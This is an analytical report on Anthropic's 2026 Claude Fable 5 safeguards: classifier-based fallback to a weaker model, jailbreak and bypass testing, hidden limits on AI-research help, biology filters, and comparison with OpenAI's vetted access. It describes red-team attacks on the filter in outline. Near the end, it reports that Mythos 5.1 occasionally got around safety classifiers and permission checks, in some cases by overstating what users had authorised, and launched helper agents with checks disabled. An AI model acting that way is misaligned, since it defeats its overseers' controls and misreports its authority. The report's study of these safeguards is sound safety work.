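Anthropic's claims were so large that some people suspected hype. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* pointed out that Mythos Preview was about as good as its rivals on some of AISI's isolated tasks. It solved more than 85% of apprentice-level tasks, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored similarly. Mythos Preview's advantage was clearer in the long network attack.

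Researchers at Epoch AI examined the public evidence in June. According to a summary on the website jc-aiwiki, they concluded that the model's improvement in building exploits was real and large, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. They were unsure how much better it was at finding flaws in practice, because spending on the search rose sharply at the same time. A weaker model with $100 million of credits might also have found thousands of flaws.

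Results reported by partners and outside testers partly answer this doubt. Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos Preview as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The model probably mattered, unless Mozilla also searched much harder the second time. Cloudflare's team thought the model had a better false alarm rate than human testers. The security company XBOW called it a "significant step up over all existing models" at exploiting websites. However, Anthropic chose which results to publish, and it was paying for much of the partners' use of the model.

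The checks on the open-source scan are better evidence, because independent security firms did most of them. Of the 1,752 reported flaws that were checked, 165 were false alarms and 493 were real but less serious than the model had estimated. Most of the findings were genuine, but Anthropic's raw counts of serious flaws should be reduced by more than a third.

If Epoch AI is right, Anthropic mainly withheld an unusual skill at building exploits. Attackers need that skill more than defenders do, although defenders also use exploits to show that a flaw is real. The restriction would be better targeted than the large counts of discovered flaws suggest. But open-weight models are improving quickly at the same skill. Z.ai reports that its *GLM-5.3* more than doubled its predecessor's scores on exploitation benchmarks and improved less at finding flaws.

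## Claude Fable 5: sending risky cybersecurity requests to a weaker model

If Mythos Preview's most dangerous ability was building exploits, Anthropic could withhold that ability without withholding the whole model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights, and therefore the same underlying hacking ability, as Claude Mythos 5, which at first went only to the Project Glasswing partners. But a filter checks requests to Fable 5, and when it detects a risky cybersecurity request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

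Most requests about biology and chemistry also go to Opus 4.8, as do attempts at distillation. In its launch post, Anthropic argued that users would much prefer an answer from Opus 4.8 to a refusal. It also admitted that it had made the filter stricter than ideal so it could launch sooner. This approach withholds only the capabilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, and only for requests that the filter flags.

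### From request to fallback

Suppose a user gives Fable 5 the code of a web browser and asks for an exploit. As the model processes the request, it computes many internal numbers, called activations. A probe, a small detector trained to recognise harmful hacking from these numbers, screens all traffic. If the probe flags the exchange, a safety classifier examines it too, and the two results together determine whether Fable 5 may continue. The check covers both the user's requests and the model's output, so it can stop a job already under way.

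Using two stages saves computation. If the probe flagged 3% of a million requests (an invented figure), the classifier would check 30,000 instead of the full million. But if the probe misses a harmful request, the classifier never checks it. Other safeguards may still catch it. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests, and it keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

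According to Anthropic's system card, the response to a blocked request depends on the product. In the web, desktop and phone apps, Opus 4.8 answers and the app notifies the user. The API, which developers use to build their own products, refuses the request by default and gives a reason. Developers can turn on automatic fallback or write their own. Otherwise, their customers get an outright refusal, which Anthropic designed the fallback to avoid.

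In July Anthropic published a list of what it wants the filter to block, with four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, authorised test attacks on a client's network | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
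| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, investigating a break-in | Allow |

Anthropic divided searches for software flaws into high-risk and low-risk categories. It wanted to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find, and to be more lenient about the rest. The category therefore depends on what other models can do, and the same search moves from high-risk to low-risk as other companies' models improve.

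### How much ability the fallback removes

Anthropic tested the underlying model without safeguards and compared it with Opus 4.8. Falling back to the weaker model can reduce the capability available to a user by at most the difference between the two.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 ÷ Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox: working exploit | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% | 10.0 |
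| ExploitBench: milestones reached | 78% | 69% | 40% | 2.0 |
| OSS-Fuzz: some control over memory | 32.4% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 1.8 |
| OSS-Fuzz: any memory crash | 80.0% | 76.7% | 61.5% | 1.3 |
| CyberGym: known flaw reproduced | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% | 1.1 |

In the Firefox test, the models had to build working exploits from crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in the browser. The test left out some of the browser's defences, including the sandbox that isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. A success therefore did not amount to taking over a real user's machine.

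ExploitBench covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It scores up to 16 milestones per flaw, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, the model must find a flaw in up-to-date open-source software without hints and begin to exploit it. In CyberGym, the model gets a general description of a known flaw and must reproduce the flaw.

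The gap between the models grows as the task gets closer to a finished attack. Opus 4.8 reproduces a described flaw almost as often as Mythos 5 does. In the Firefox test, it often gained partial control of the program but rarely produced a complete exploit. The fallback therefore removes much of the ability to build an attack but only a little of the ability to confirm a known weakness. This suits defenders fairly well, since they need exploits less than attackers do.

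As with a low effort setting, an attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. If attempts were independent, 24 tries with Opus 4.8 would give the same chance of success as one try with Mythos 5. The real number could be much higher, since Opus 4.8's 22 successes may have come from a few easy crashes. For this kind of task, the fallback means an attacker needs more attempts, but it doesn't make the attack impossible.

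Without its filter, Fable 5 would be about as dangerous as the model Anthropic had kept from the public in April. AISI found that Mythos 5 completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts, as many as the newer version of Mythos Preview. But no model AISI had tested could complete a similar network with basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, though the best attempts reached step 21 of 23.

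### What an attacker has after 27 turns

The filter flagged Fable 5 in 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs (99.3%). This took an average of 27 turns, or steps of the model's work, and each run could last up to 300 turns. Someone with bad intentions would therefore get some work out of the stronger model before Opus 4.8 took over.

The delay makes sense because attacks and ordinary programming both start with reading code and setting up tools, so the filter has little to distinguish them by at first. 10a Labs, one of the outside testing companies, found that the filter reacted both to risky words and to the overall pattern of an operation once enough of its parts had appeared.

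The early turns probably contain little that is ready to use. In a separate set of cyber tests, Anthropic made Fable 5 stop when flagged instead of falling back to a weaker model, and it made no progress on any of the tasks. But progress in such tests means measurable steps towards an attack, and an explanation of where a flaw lies could help a skilled attacker without counting as progress.

If Opus 4.8 takes over a conversation in which Fable 5 has already analysed the flaw, it might get further than it would starting from scratch. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the filter fired so consistently, but it published no separate scores for the two models working in sequence. A direct test would give Opus 4.8 the first 27 turns of Fable 5's work and compare its results with the 40% of milestones it reaches alone.

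The 99.3% also comes from runs in which nobody tried to hide what they were doing. An attacker who knows about the filter would try to avoid it.

### The fallback model can do harm too

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) said on launch day that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. The Firefox results only partly support this claim, and Anthropic's own tests of the safeguards suggest otherwise.

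For those tests, Anthropic wrote a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting flaws, developing ransomware and compromising a target system. It chose tasks that models at the level of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that any failure would be due to the safeguards and not a lack of ability. An automated attacker got the newer Opus 4.8 to complete 57% of the shorter tasks despite its normal safeguards. Some of these were very simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, and Anthropic does not consider them representative of real attacks.

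The case for the fallback holds even if Opus 4.8 can cause harm, because Opus 4.8 was already on sale. Anyone whose request Fable 5 passes to Opus 4.8 could have sent it there directly, so a refusal would inconvenience legitimate users without depriving attackers of anything. For the same reason, the fallback cannot make the public safer than it was before Fable 5 came out. It keeps the risk from flagged requests at about the level Anthropic accepted when it released Opus 4.8, even if that decision was a mistake.

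### How well the filter resisted attack

Testers looked for two kinds of jailbreak. A narrow one gets the model to do a specific harmful task, while a universal one unlocks most or all of them. Anthropic reported these results at launch:

| Tester | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts over roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks on simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | None |
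| AISI | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions within hours, later some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs | At least five days | One Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours | No ransomware |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later said that all the testers before launch had spent thousands of hours in total. The low success rates deserve some caution because participants in the public bounty and most of the outside companies attacked Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself. Participants in the bounties also could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, which real attackers might be able to do. The automated attacker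 could go back and try again, but it still completed only 5% of the tasks.

AISI's result is the most worrying in the table. Its testers got answers to offensive questions within hours, even though another outside partner had found that none of 30 publicly known jailbreaks worked on such questions. The filter evidently stopped old methods better than new ones. AISI could not reliably get the model to complete long attacks, but it was still working on this when Fable 5 came out. It also warned against judging the strength of the safeguards by how long its testers took, since they had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test.

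Anthropic had expected the filter to withstand only several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to detect successful attacks and fix the weaknesses they exposed. This defence works best against criminals who need to attack many targets over a long period, because Anthropic has time to notice them. It works less well against a government with one valuable target, which might need to succeed only once.

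### A bypass that gave attackers nothing new

Researchers at Amazon also found a bypass, and their report led to the temporary suspension of both models in June. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

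The bypass gave attackers almost no uplift. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which can find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's own tests. The change therefore inconvenienced programmers while withholding very little from attackers. It may still have been worthwhile if the old classifier's weakness could have led to something worse, or if the government would not have allowed Fable 5 back without the change.

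The episode also showed that a company and a government can disagree about whether a jailbreak is serious. Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks from 0 to 4, based on how much ability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could discover it. If a jailbreak adds nothing to the tools attackers already have, it scores 0 regardless of the other three factors.

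Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model reveal the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is sensible, but somebody has to judge what attackers can already do, and a developer that wants to keep selling its model has a reason to overestimate it. Anthropic says that CAISI provided an outside check in this case by testing the old and new safeguards, and agreed that both were very strong.

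### What legitimate users lost

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. The fallback made little difference for most people. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 with its fallback switched on still scored four points higher than second-place Opus 4.8 on a general index of AI ability.

The average rate can be low even if the rate for security workers is very high. If 2% of all sessions came from security workers and the filter diverted all of those sessions and no others, the overall rate would be only 2%. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic lists incident response as benign, so at least some of these were false alarms by Anthropic's own standard.

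Many false alarms resulted from a deliberate choice. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who slightly evades the filters may only get harmless requests near the boundary through. However, a wider margin also sends more defenders' requests to the weaker model.

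The targetedness ratio from Anderljung and Hazell can help estimate whether fallback is better than refusal. Suppose the filter catches 99.3% of misuse, as it did on ExploitBench, and 5% of legitimate sessions. If it refuses everything it catches, attackers and legitimate users lose the whole answer, and the ratio is about 20 (99.3 / 5). With fallback, they lose only the difference between the two models' answers. An attacker who wants a Firefox exploit is 90% less likely to succeed. If a legitimate user loses a tenth of the answer's value (an invented figure), the ratio rises to about 180.

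The advantage disappears when attackers and defenders want the same thing. Switching to Opus 4.8 lowers the chance of reproducing known flaws, as in CyberGym, by about 7% whatever the user's purpose, so the ratio is 20 again. Fallback is well targeted only where misuse depends on the stronger model and legitimate use does not.

Some of the frustrated users could also leave. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests among AI models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. If they moved to a model with weaker safeguards, Anthropic would lose business because of the filter without reducing the risk.

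### The hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic originally also limited Fable 5's help with developing frontier AI, such as building the systems that train large models or designing specialised chips. It worried that the model would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. These requests stayed with Fable 5 instead of going to Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 gave less useful answers and users received no notice.

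Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the system card's original wording. Anthropic listed three possible ways to limit the model: altering the user's prompt before the model read it, adding a "steering vector" (a set of numbers that shifts the model's activations in a chosen direction), or using a small amount of extra training to change how the model responds. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

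Researchers protested widely, and by 11 June Anthropic had replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to an Opus model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi notes that the reversal took less than 48 hours. Anthropic continued to restrict the same kinds of request.

The hidden limits drew anger even though the visible filters interrupted far more work, so the number of people affected cannot explain it. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and described the hidden limits as the damaging part. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with Anthropic's goals.

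Their objection has a practical basis. Someone who sees a notice can rephrase the request, apply for access or use another company's model, but someone who gets a secretly weakened answer may believe it. An engineer who asks Fable 5 to evaluate a chip design could abandon a good idea because the analysis was poor, and would have no way to know that the restriction caused the mistake.

The uncertainty also affects people whose answers are never limited. If about one answer in 3,300 is deliberately made worse and none is labeled, anyone working near the restricted subjects has to wonder whether each bad answer was deliberate. Researchers who measure Fable 5's ability at AI development could not tell whether a low score was due to the model's ability or the limits.

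Secrecy also makes false alarms harder to correct, because it removes the complaints that Saltzer and Schroeder relied on to expose faults. Rob T. Lee could complain because he knew his work had been diverted, but a researcher whose harmless question triggered a hidden limit would not have known to complain. Anthropic would have had to find such errors itself, and would have had little commercial reason to look hard, since the people it was slowing down included its competitors.

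One advantage of hidden limits is that a weakened answer doesn't reveal that the filter has fired. A visible block does, which makes it easier for an evader to try variations until one gets through. But Anthropic had announced the limits in its public system card, so the competitors most likely to evade them knew to be suspicious, while an engineer who had never read the card was more likely to be fooled.

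### What Anthropic later allowed again

Anthropic has since narrowed the filter but kept the design. With Claude Opus 5, it allowed users to search source code for flaws. It extended this permission to everyone with Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. Anthropic says in that model's system card that the safeguards otherwise aim to block the same risky uses as before. They produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's. Axios reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users.

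The change fits the test results. Opus 4.8 was close to Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws, so blocking that work added little protection. The gap in building exploits was large, which gave Anthropic a reason to keep blocking exploit development. The argument is weaker for unknown flaws. In July Anthropic still intended to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other models would miss. A model that is allowed to search any source code will sometimes find such flaws, and the filter cannot easily identify those searches in advance.

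By September, Anthropic had also caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It found these while monitoring its own staff's use of the model. Together with cases in which the model started helper agents with permission checks disabled, they made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. Fable's filter was built to resist people, but it may also have to withstand a model that tries to get around it to finish a task.

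Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the latest version, from November. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again share one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early tests, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards equally robust. If this reduction and the earlier one applied to the same users and the same kind of work, together they would remove about 84% of the original interruptions. The filter still blocks exploit writing and penetration testing (authorised test attacks), which Anthropic lists as high-risk.

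Fable 5.2 still produces false alarms. Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %* describes an independent evaluation in which Fable 5.2 passed a request to Opus 4.8 although the user only wanted a plan for making an application more secure. Le Goff points out that selecting Fable 5.2 in the menu does not guarantee that it wrote a given answer, so anyone comparing models has to check the notices.

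Claude Enterprise customers who have not passed the cyber vetting can now use some of Mythos 5.2's withheld ability through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and tracks repairs. They do not get direct access to the model. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. Finding such bugs helps defenders, but it could also help attackers if Fable 5.2 searched code equally well.

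Anthropic has also strengthened protection against distillation, because a rival model distilled from Fable could reproduce its abilities without the filter. Help Net Security reports that the methods now used in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99% in Anthropic's earlier measurements.

The routing has become stricter since launch, when flagged requests went to the most recent Opus model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but Fable 5.2 still sends cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, while biology requests now go to Opus 5. The likely reason is that the newer Opus models are too good at hacking. In a test of 1,829 published flaws, Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3%, close to Mythos 5.2's 89.6%.

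Keeping an old model as the fallback means that new models don't improve the answers to flagged requests. This works only if attackers can't choose Opus 5.5 instead, so that model needs its own filter. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi describes the cyber safeguards of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as similar. He also reports that Mythos 5.2 scores near the maximum on ExploitBench, where Opus 4.8 reached 40% of the milestones. False alarms have become rarer since June, but each one now drops the user further below the model they chose.

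## Claude Fable 5 in biology: restricting knowledge that also serves medicine

In cybersecurity, the fallback worked best where attackers needed working exploits and most defenders did not. Biology has fewer tasks that only an attacker needs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom.

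The dual-use objection is that a filter that withholds dangerous biology also withholds it from people who develop treatments and vaccines, while someone planning a weapon can describe the same work as medical research. If the filter cannot distinguish between them, it slows medicine to prevent an attack that may never come. People also die when treatments are delayed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that a disease killed his father a few years before a cure arrived, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026).

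Anthropic accepted this cost in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests going to the weaker Opus 4.8.

### From a few forbidden questions to a whole subject

Earlier Claude models blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain this was enough. It worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with highly risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. Anthropic later said that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

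Anthropic's scaling policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological danger. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to developing new weapons.

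Anthropic treats Mythos 5, the underlying model, as having reached CB-1, like many of its predecessors. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than before.

The thresholds need different filters. A narrow filter may be enough for CB-1, because a developer can list the known weapons and the subjects connected with them. No such list is possible for weapons that don't exist yet, and much of the work towards a new weapon would look like ordinary research. This is probably why concern about new weapons led Anthropic to restrict a whole subject.

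However, the filter is weakest against some of the groups that prompted it. Anthropic concedes that a highly sophisticated state that tried hard could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic does not believe such states are currently prioritizing this.

### A prediction useful for gene therapy and for harm

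Anthropic illustrated its concern with a test from gene therapy. Adeno-associated viruses do not cause disease, and gene therapies use them to carry DNA into a patient's cells. Dyno Therapeutics supplied 1,000 unpublished variants of the virus's outer shell, and the models had to estimate how likely each was to assemble properly. Accurate predictions help researchers avoid testing shells that fail, but Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

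Mythos 5 beat a specialised protein model through reasoning alone, although Anthropic had not trained it for this task. This is good evidence for the dual-use objection, because no filter could block the harmful uses of this ability without also blocking the beneficial ones.

The test is weaker evidence for falling back to Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 also beat the specialised model by reasoning alone. Mythos 5's clearest advantage came when Anthropic supplied potentially misleading training data from a different type of the virus. Opus 4.8 did worse with this data, while Mythos 5's performance held steady, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement. Shell assembly is also the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and predicting it is much easier than designing a working virus.

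### Small trials with experts

Anthropic's doubts about CB-2 came largely from exercises with small groups of scientists. In one, five teams planned a catastrophic biological scenario on paper, using an early version of Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an operations expert and someone skilled at using language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but reviewers who tested the plans found critical gaps in every one.

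A similar chemistry trial compared seven PhD chemists who used the model with three who had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the internet group, but three people are a very small comparison group, and Anthropic describes no comparison group for the biology trial.

The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams. Expert graders estimated that such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

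Anthropic suggests that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. The result is consistent with that, since generalists would take the top two places one time in five if all six teams were equally good. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show that the specialists would have won without it. Nobody did the same work unaided, so the time saved is also an estimate.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was still below CB-2 mainly because the model rarely had ideas that reviewers considered new and its strategic judgement was poor. It sometimes noticed a flaw in a plan and carried on anyway. It also made arithmetic errors and presented invented figures as confidently as sourced ones. Such mistakes give some protection against misuse in biology, although they would be dangerous in a business agent.

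That protection may not last. Anthropic expects that better tools and prompts could reduce some of the errors, including the invented data. Experts can also correct mistakes that would stop a novice, and in the chemistry trials, users with more expertise got more out of the model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team's work on new weapons and materially improve its chances of success. It thought the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

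Anthropic could not check whether the biological designs would work. It weighed written plans and expert opinions, including, for Mythos 5, those of an outside panel from the consultancy Deloitte. In September, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the next version, Mythos 5.1, also fell short of CB-2. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that this judgement relies largely on subjective evidence. It adds that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although the company had let outsiders examine a near-final version for several other risks. The objection is fair, particularly since Anthropic admits that it is less sure than it used to be.

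### What a trial with novices can settle

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with work in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models from mid-2025 or only the internet for a series of tasks that resembled work with viruses. The models did not significantly improve completion of the core series, which was the main measure. About 5% of the people with models completed it, compared with about 7% of the others.

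These percentages represent four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the success rate. An analysis that pooled the separate tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6 times. A very large benefit to novices is therefore unlikely, but the trial doesn't rule out a moderate one.

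It also tested models about a year older than Mythos 5, and the newer model may give better instructions and correct more of a beginner's mistakes. Most importantly, the study tested novices, the people described in CB-1, but Anthropic widened its filter mainly because of what experts might do. An expert who already has the manual skills may need only the planning and analysis that a model can provide, so even a conclusive negative result for novices would not address the concern about experts.

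The trial does give a reason to doubt that high scores on written tests show how much a model helps people in a laboratory. Mythos 5 scored 56% on a set of virology questions with images, compared with an average of 22% for human experts, but nobody has shown that it improves its users' laboratory work by a similar factor.

### What the fallback takes away

Opus 4.8 is also good at biology. Anthropic's tests without the new safeguards show how much a user loses by falling back to it.

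| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 56% | 47% | 16% |
| Biological data problems that human experts could not solve | 46.1% | 40.0% | 13% |
| Finding and fixing errors in laboratory protocols | 66.7% | 59.6% | 11% |
| Inferring a molecule's function from its structure | 87.2% | 79.0% | 9% |
| Organic chemistry | 90.1% | 86.2% | 4% |

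The fallback cut the success rate by 90% in the Firefox hacking test, but it cut the score by 4% to 16% on these biology tests. The loss would be similar whether the user was developing a medicine or a weapon. The narrow filter on weapons questions also covers Opus 4.8, so the fallback does not give access to subjects Anthropic already blocked.

The gap may be wider in open-ended research. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. Its protein designers said Mythos 5 sped up parts of drug design about tenfold, and they found strong drug candidates for 9 of the 14 proteins they targeted. If the same ability would help a weapons programme as much, the fallback gives more protection than the table suggests, but it also deprives medical researchers of more help.

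### Researchers who could not ask about cells

The launch filter blocked basic questions as well as advanced research. In June, the Indian newspaper Mint carried a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fable 5 had refused a user's request, "Tell me about mitochondria." Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, said the model would not respond even to "hello". He suspected that biology in his earlier chats had triggered the filter, which would mean it was reacting to his profession rather than his message.

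Anthropic told the newspaper that it had needed to be "overly conservative" at first. On 7 August it introduced a more precise filter, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. To build it, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmless requests, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then explain laboratory results and symptoms, teach biology, and help health professionals with more clinical work.

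It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update removed most of the interruptions but probably much less than 85% of the harm to medicine, because the remaining interruptions affected the people who had the most use for a stronger model.

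Anthropic's own scientists did not face the same limits. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* presented results from its Mythos and Opus models while its most capable model still blocked customers' research tasks. In September, The Korea Times reported that the company had set up a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, which a spokesperson said was not specifically for drug discovery. But Anthropic has ambitions in medicine and decides which other researchers may use its best model, so outsiders have reason to want a say in the vetting.

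### Access for vetted biologists

At launch, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to use the model without the biology and chemistry filter "in the coming weeks". Axios reported the same day that wider access to Mythos 5 had no clear timeline. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced an access programme developed with the US government, but said only that enrolment for scientists would open soon.

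By late November, scientists could apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists Anthropic's newest restricted model as available to life scientists vetted through the program. Members get safeguards that are more permissive for biology on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The promised wait was weeks, but for general applicants it was at least three months.

Anderljung and Hazell proposed a similar arrangement for drug-discovery models in 2023. They would filter out the most toxic compounds, let researchers apply for exceptions, and log who requested what. They thought controls outside AI were probably even more important, such as requiring companies that synthesise chemicals to screen their orders. Those controls also apply to people who use a stolen or open-weight model, and they don't block ordinary biology questions.

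Vetting users answers the dual-use objection better than a more precise filter can, because when a vaccine developer and a weapon maker send the same request, only information about the sender can tell them apart. But an employer's name does not prove good intentions, and a small company or a university in a poorer country may find it harder to qualify than a large drug firm.

### How much danger would justify the filter

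The misuse-use tradeoff is between the harm a restriction prevents and the legitimate value it destroys. Suppose the stronger model's advantage over the fallback is worth $1 billion a year to biology and medicine, and a biological catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The last column of the table shows how much unfiltered access would have to raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe for each arrangement to break even. All the figures are invented.

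| Arrangement | Misuse prevented | Legitimate value lost | Targetedness ratio | Break-even rise in yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch filter | 99% | 99% | 1.0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| August filter | 99% | 60% | 1.65 | 1 in 16,500 |
| August filter plus vetted access | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 1 in 47,500 |

In this example, vetted access lets a few misusers through but is still much easier to justify than the launch filter. That filter diverted nearly all biology requests, so it was hardly targeted, and only the size of a possible catastrophe could justify it. A temporary broad filter was defensible on those grounds, given how uncertain Anthropic was about CB-2, but it became harder to defend the longer qualified researchers had to wait.

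Nobody knows how much the risk really rises. The most useful experiment would give equally skilled experts either Mythos or the fallback model, and have independent judges compare their results on harmless laboratory work that requires the same skills as dangerous work. If the two groups did equally well, switching to the fallback would withhold little from anyone, and Anthropic could narrow the filter. A large advantage for Mythos would support keeping the current filter, as would red-team tests in which people got dangerous work past a narrower filter by presenting it as medicine.

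Confirmed attempts at misuse would also support a broader filter. Anthropic said in September that it had found cases where its systems could have contributed to biological weapons development, but The Korea Times reports that some were sceptical. Independent confirmation would make the claim more persuasive.

The case for a narrower filter would be stronger if misusers could get the same ability elsewhere. Anthropic's cheaper models already come close to Mythos. On a 24-hour protein-design test, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards removed, scored 82.6%. Opus 5.5 came out three weeks after the restricted Mythos 5.1 and beat its score of 79.1%. Anthropic can filter its own cheaper models, but it could not filter an open-weight model with the same score.

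## GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra: capability according to who the user is

In cybersecurity, OpenAI also relies mainly on vetting its users. Since February 2026 it has let verified defenders use its models for security work that the models refuse to do for everyone else. In June the US government began choosing users too, first by nationality and then company by company.

### How OpenAI decides whom to trust

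By December 2025, the success rate of OpenAI's models in hacking contests had risen from 27% with GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. That month, according to Swiss IT Magazine's *OpenAI verschärft Sicherheitskonzept für eigene KI-Modelle*, OpenAI described a plan to block suspicious requests or redirect them to less capable models, and to give security professionals different levels of access.

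OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that was its best at hacking at the time. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the company said it wanted to hinder well-meaning security work less often while still preventing misuse. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, while a few organisations got more permissive models through partnerships, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* explains.

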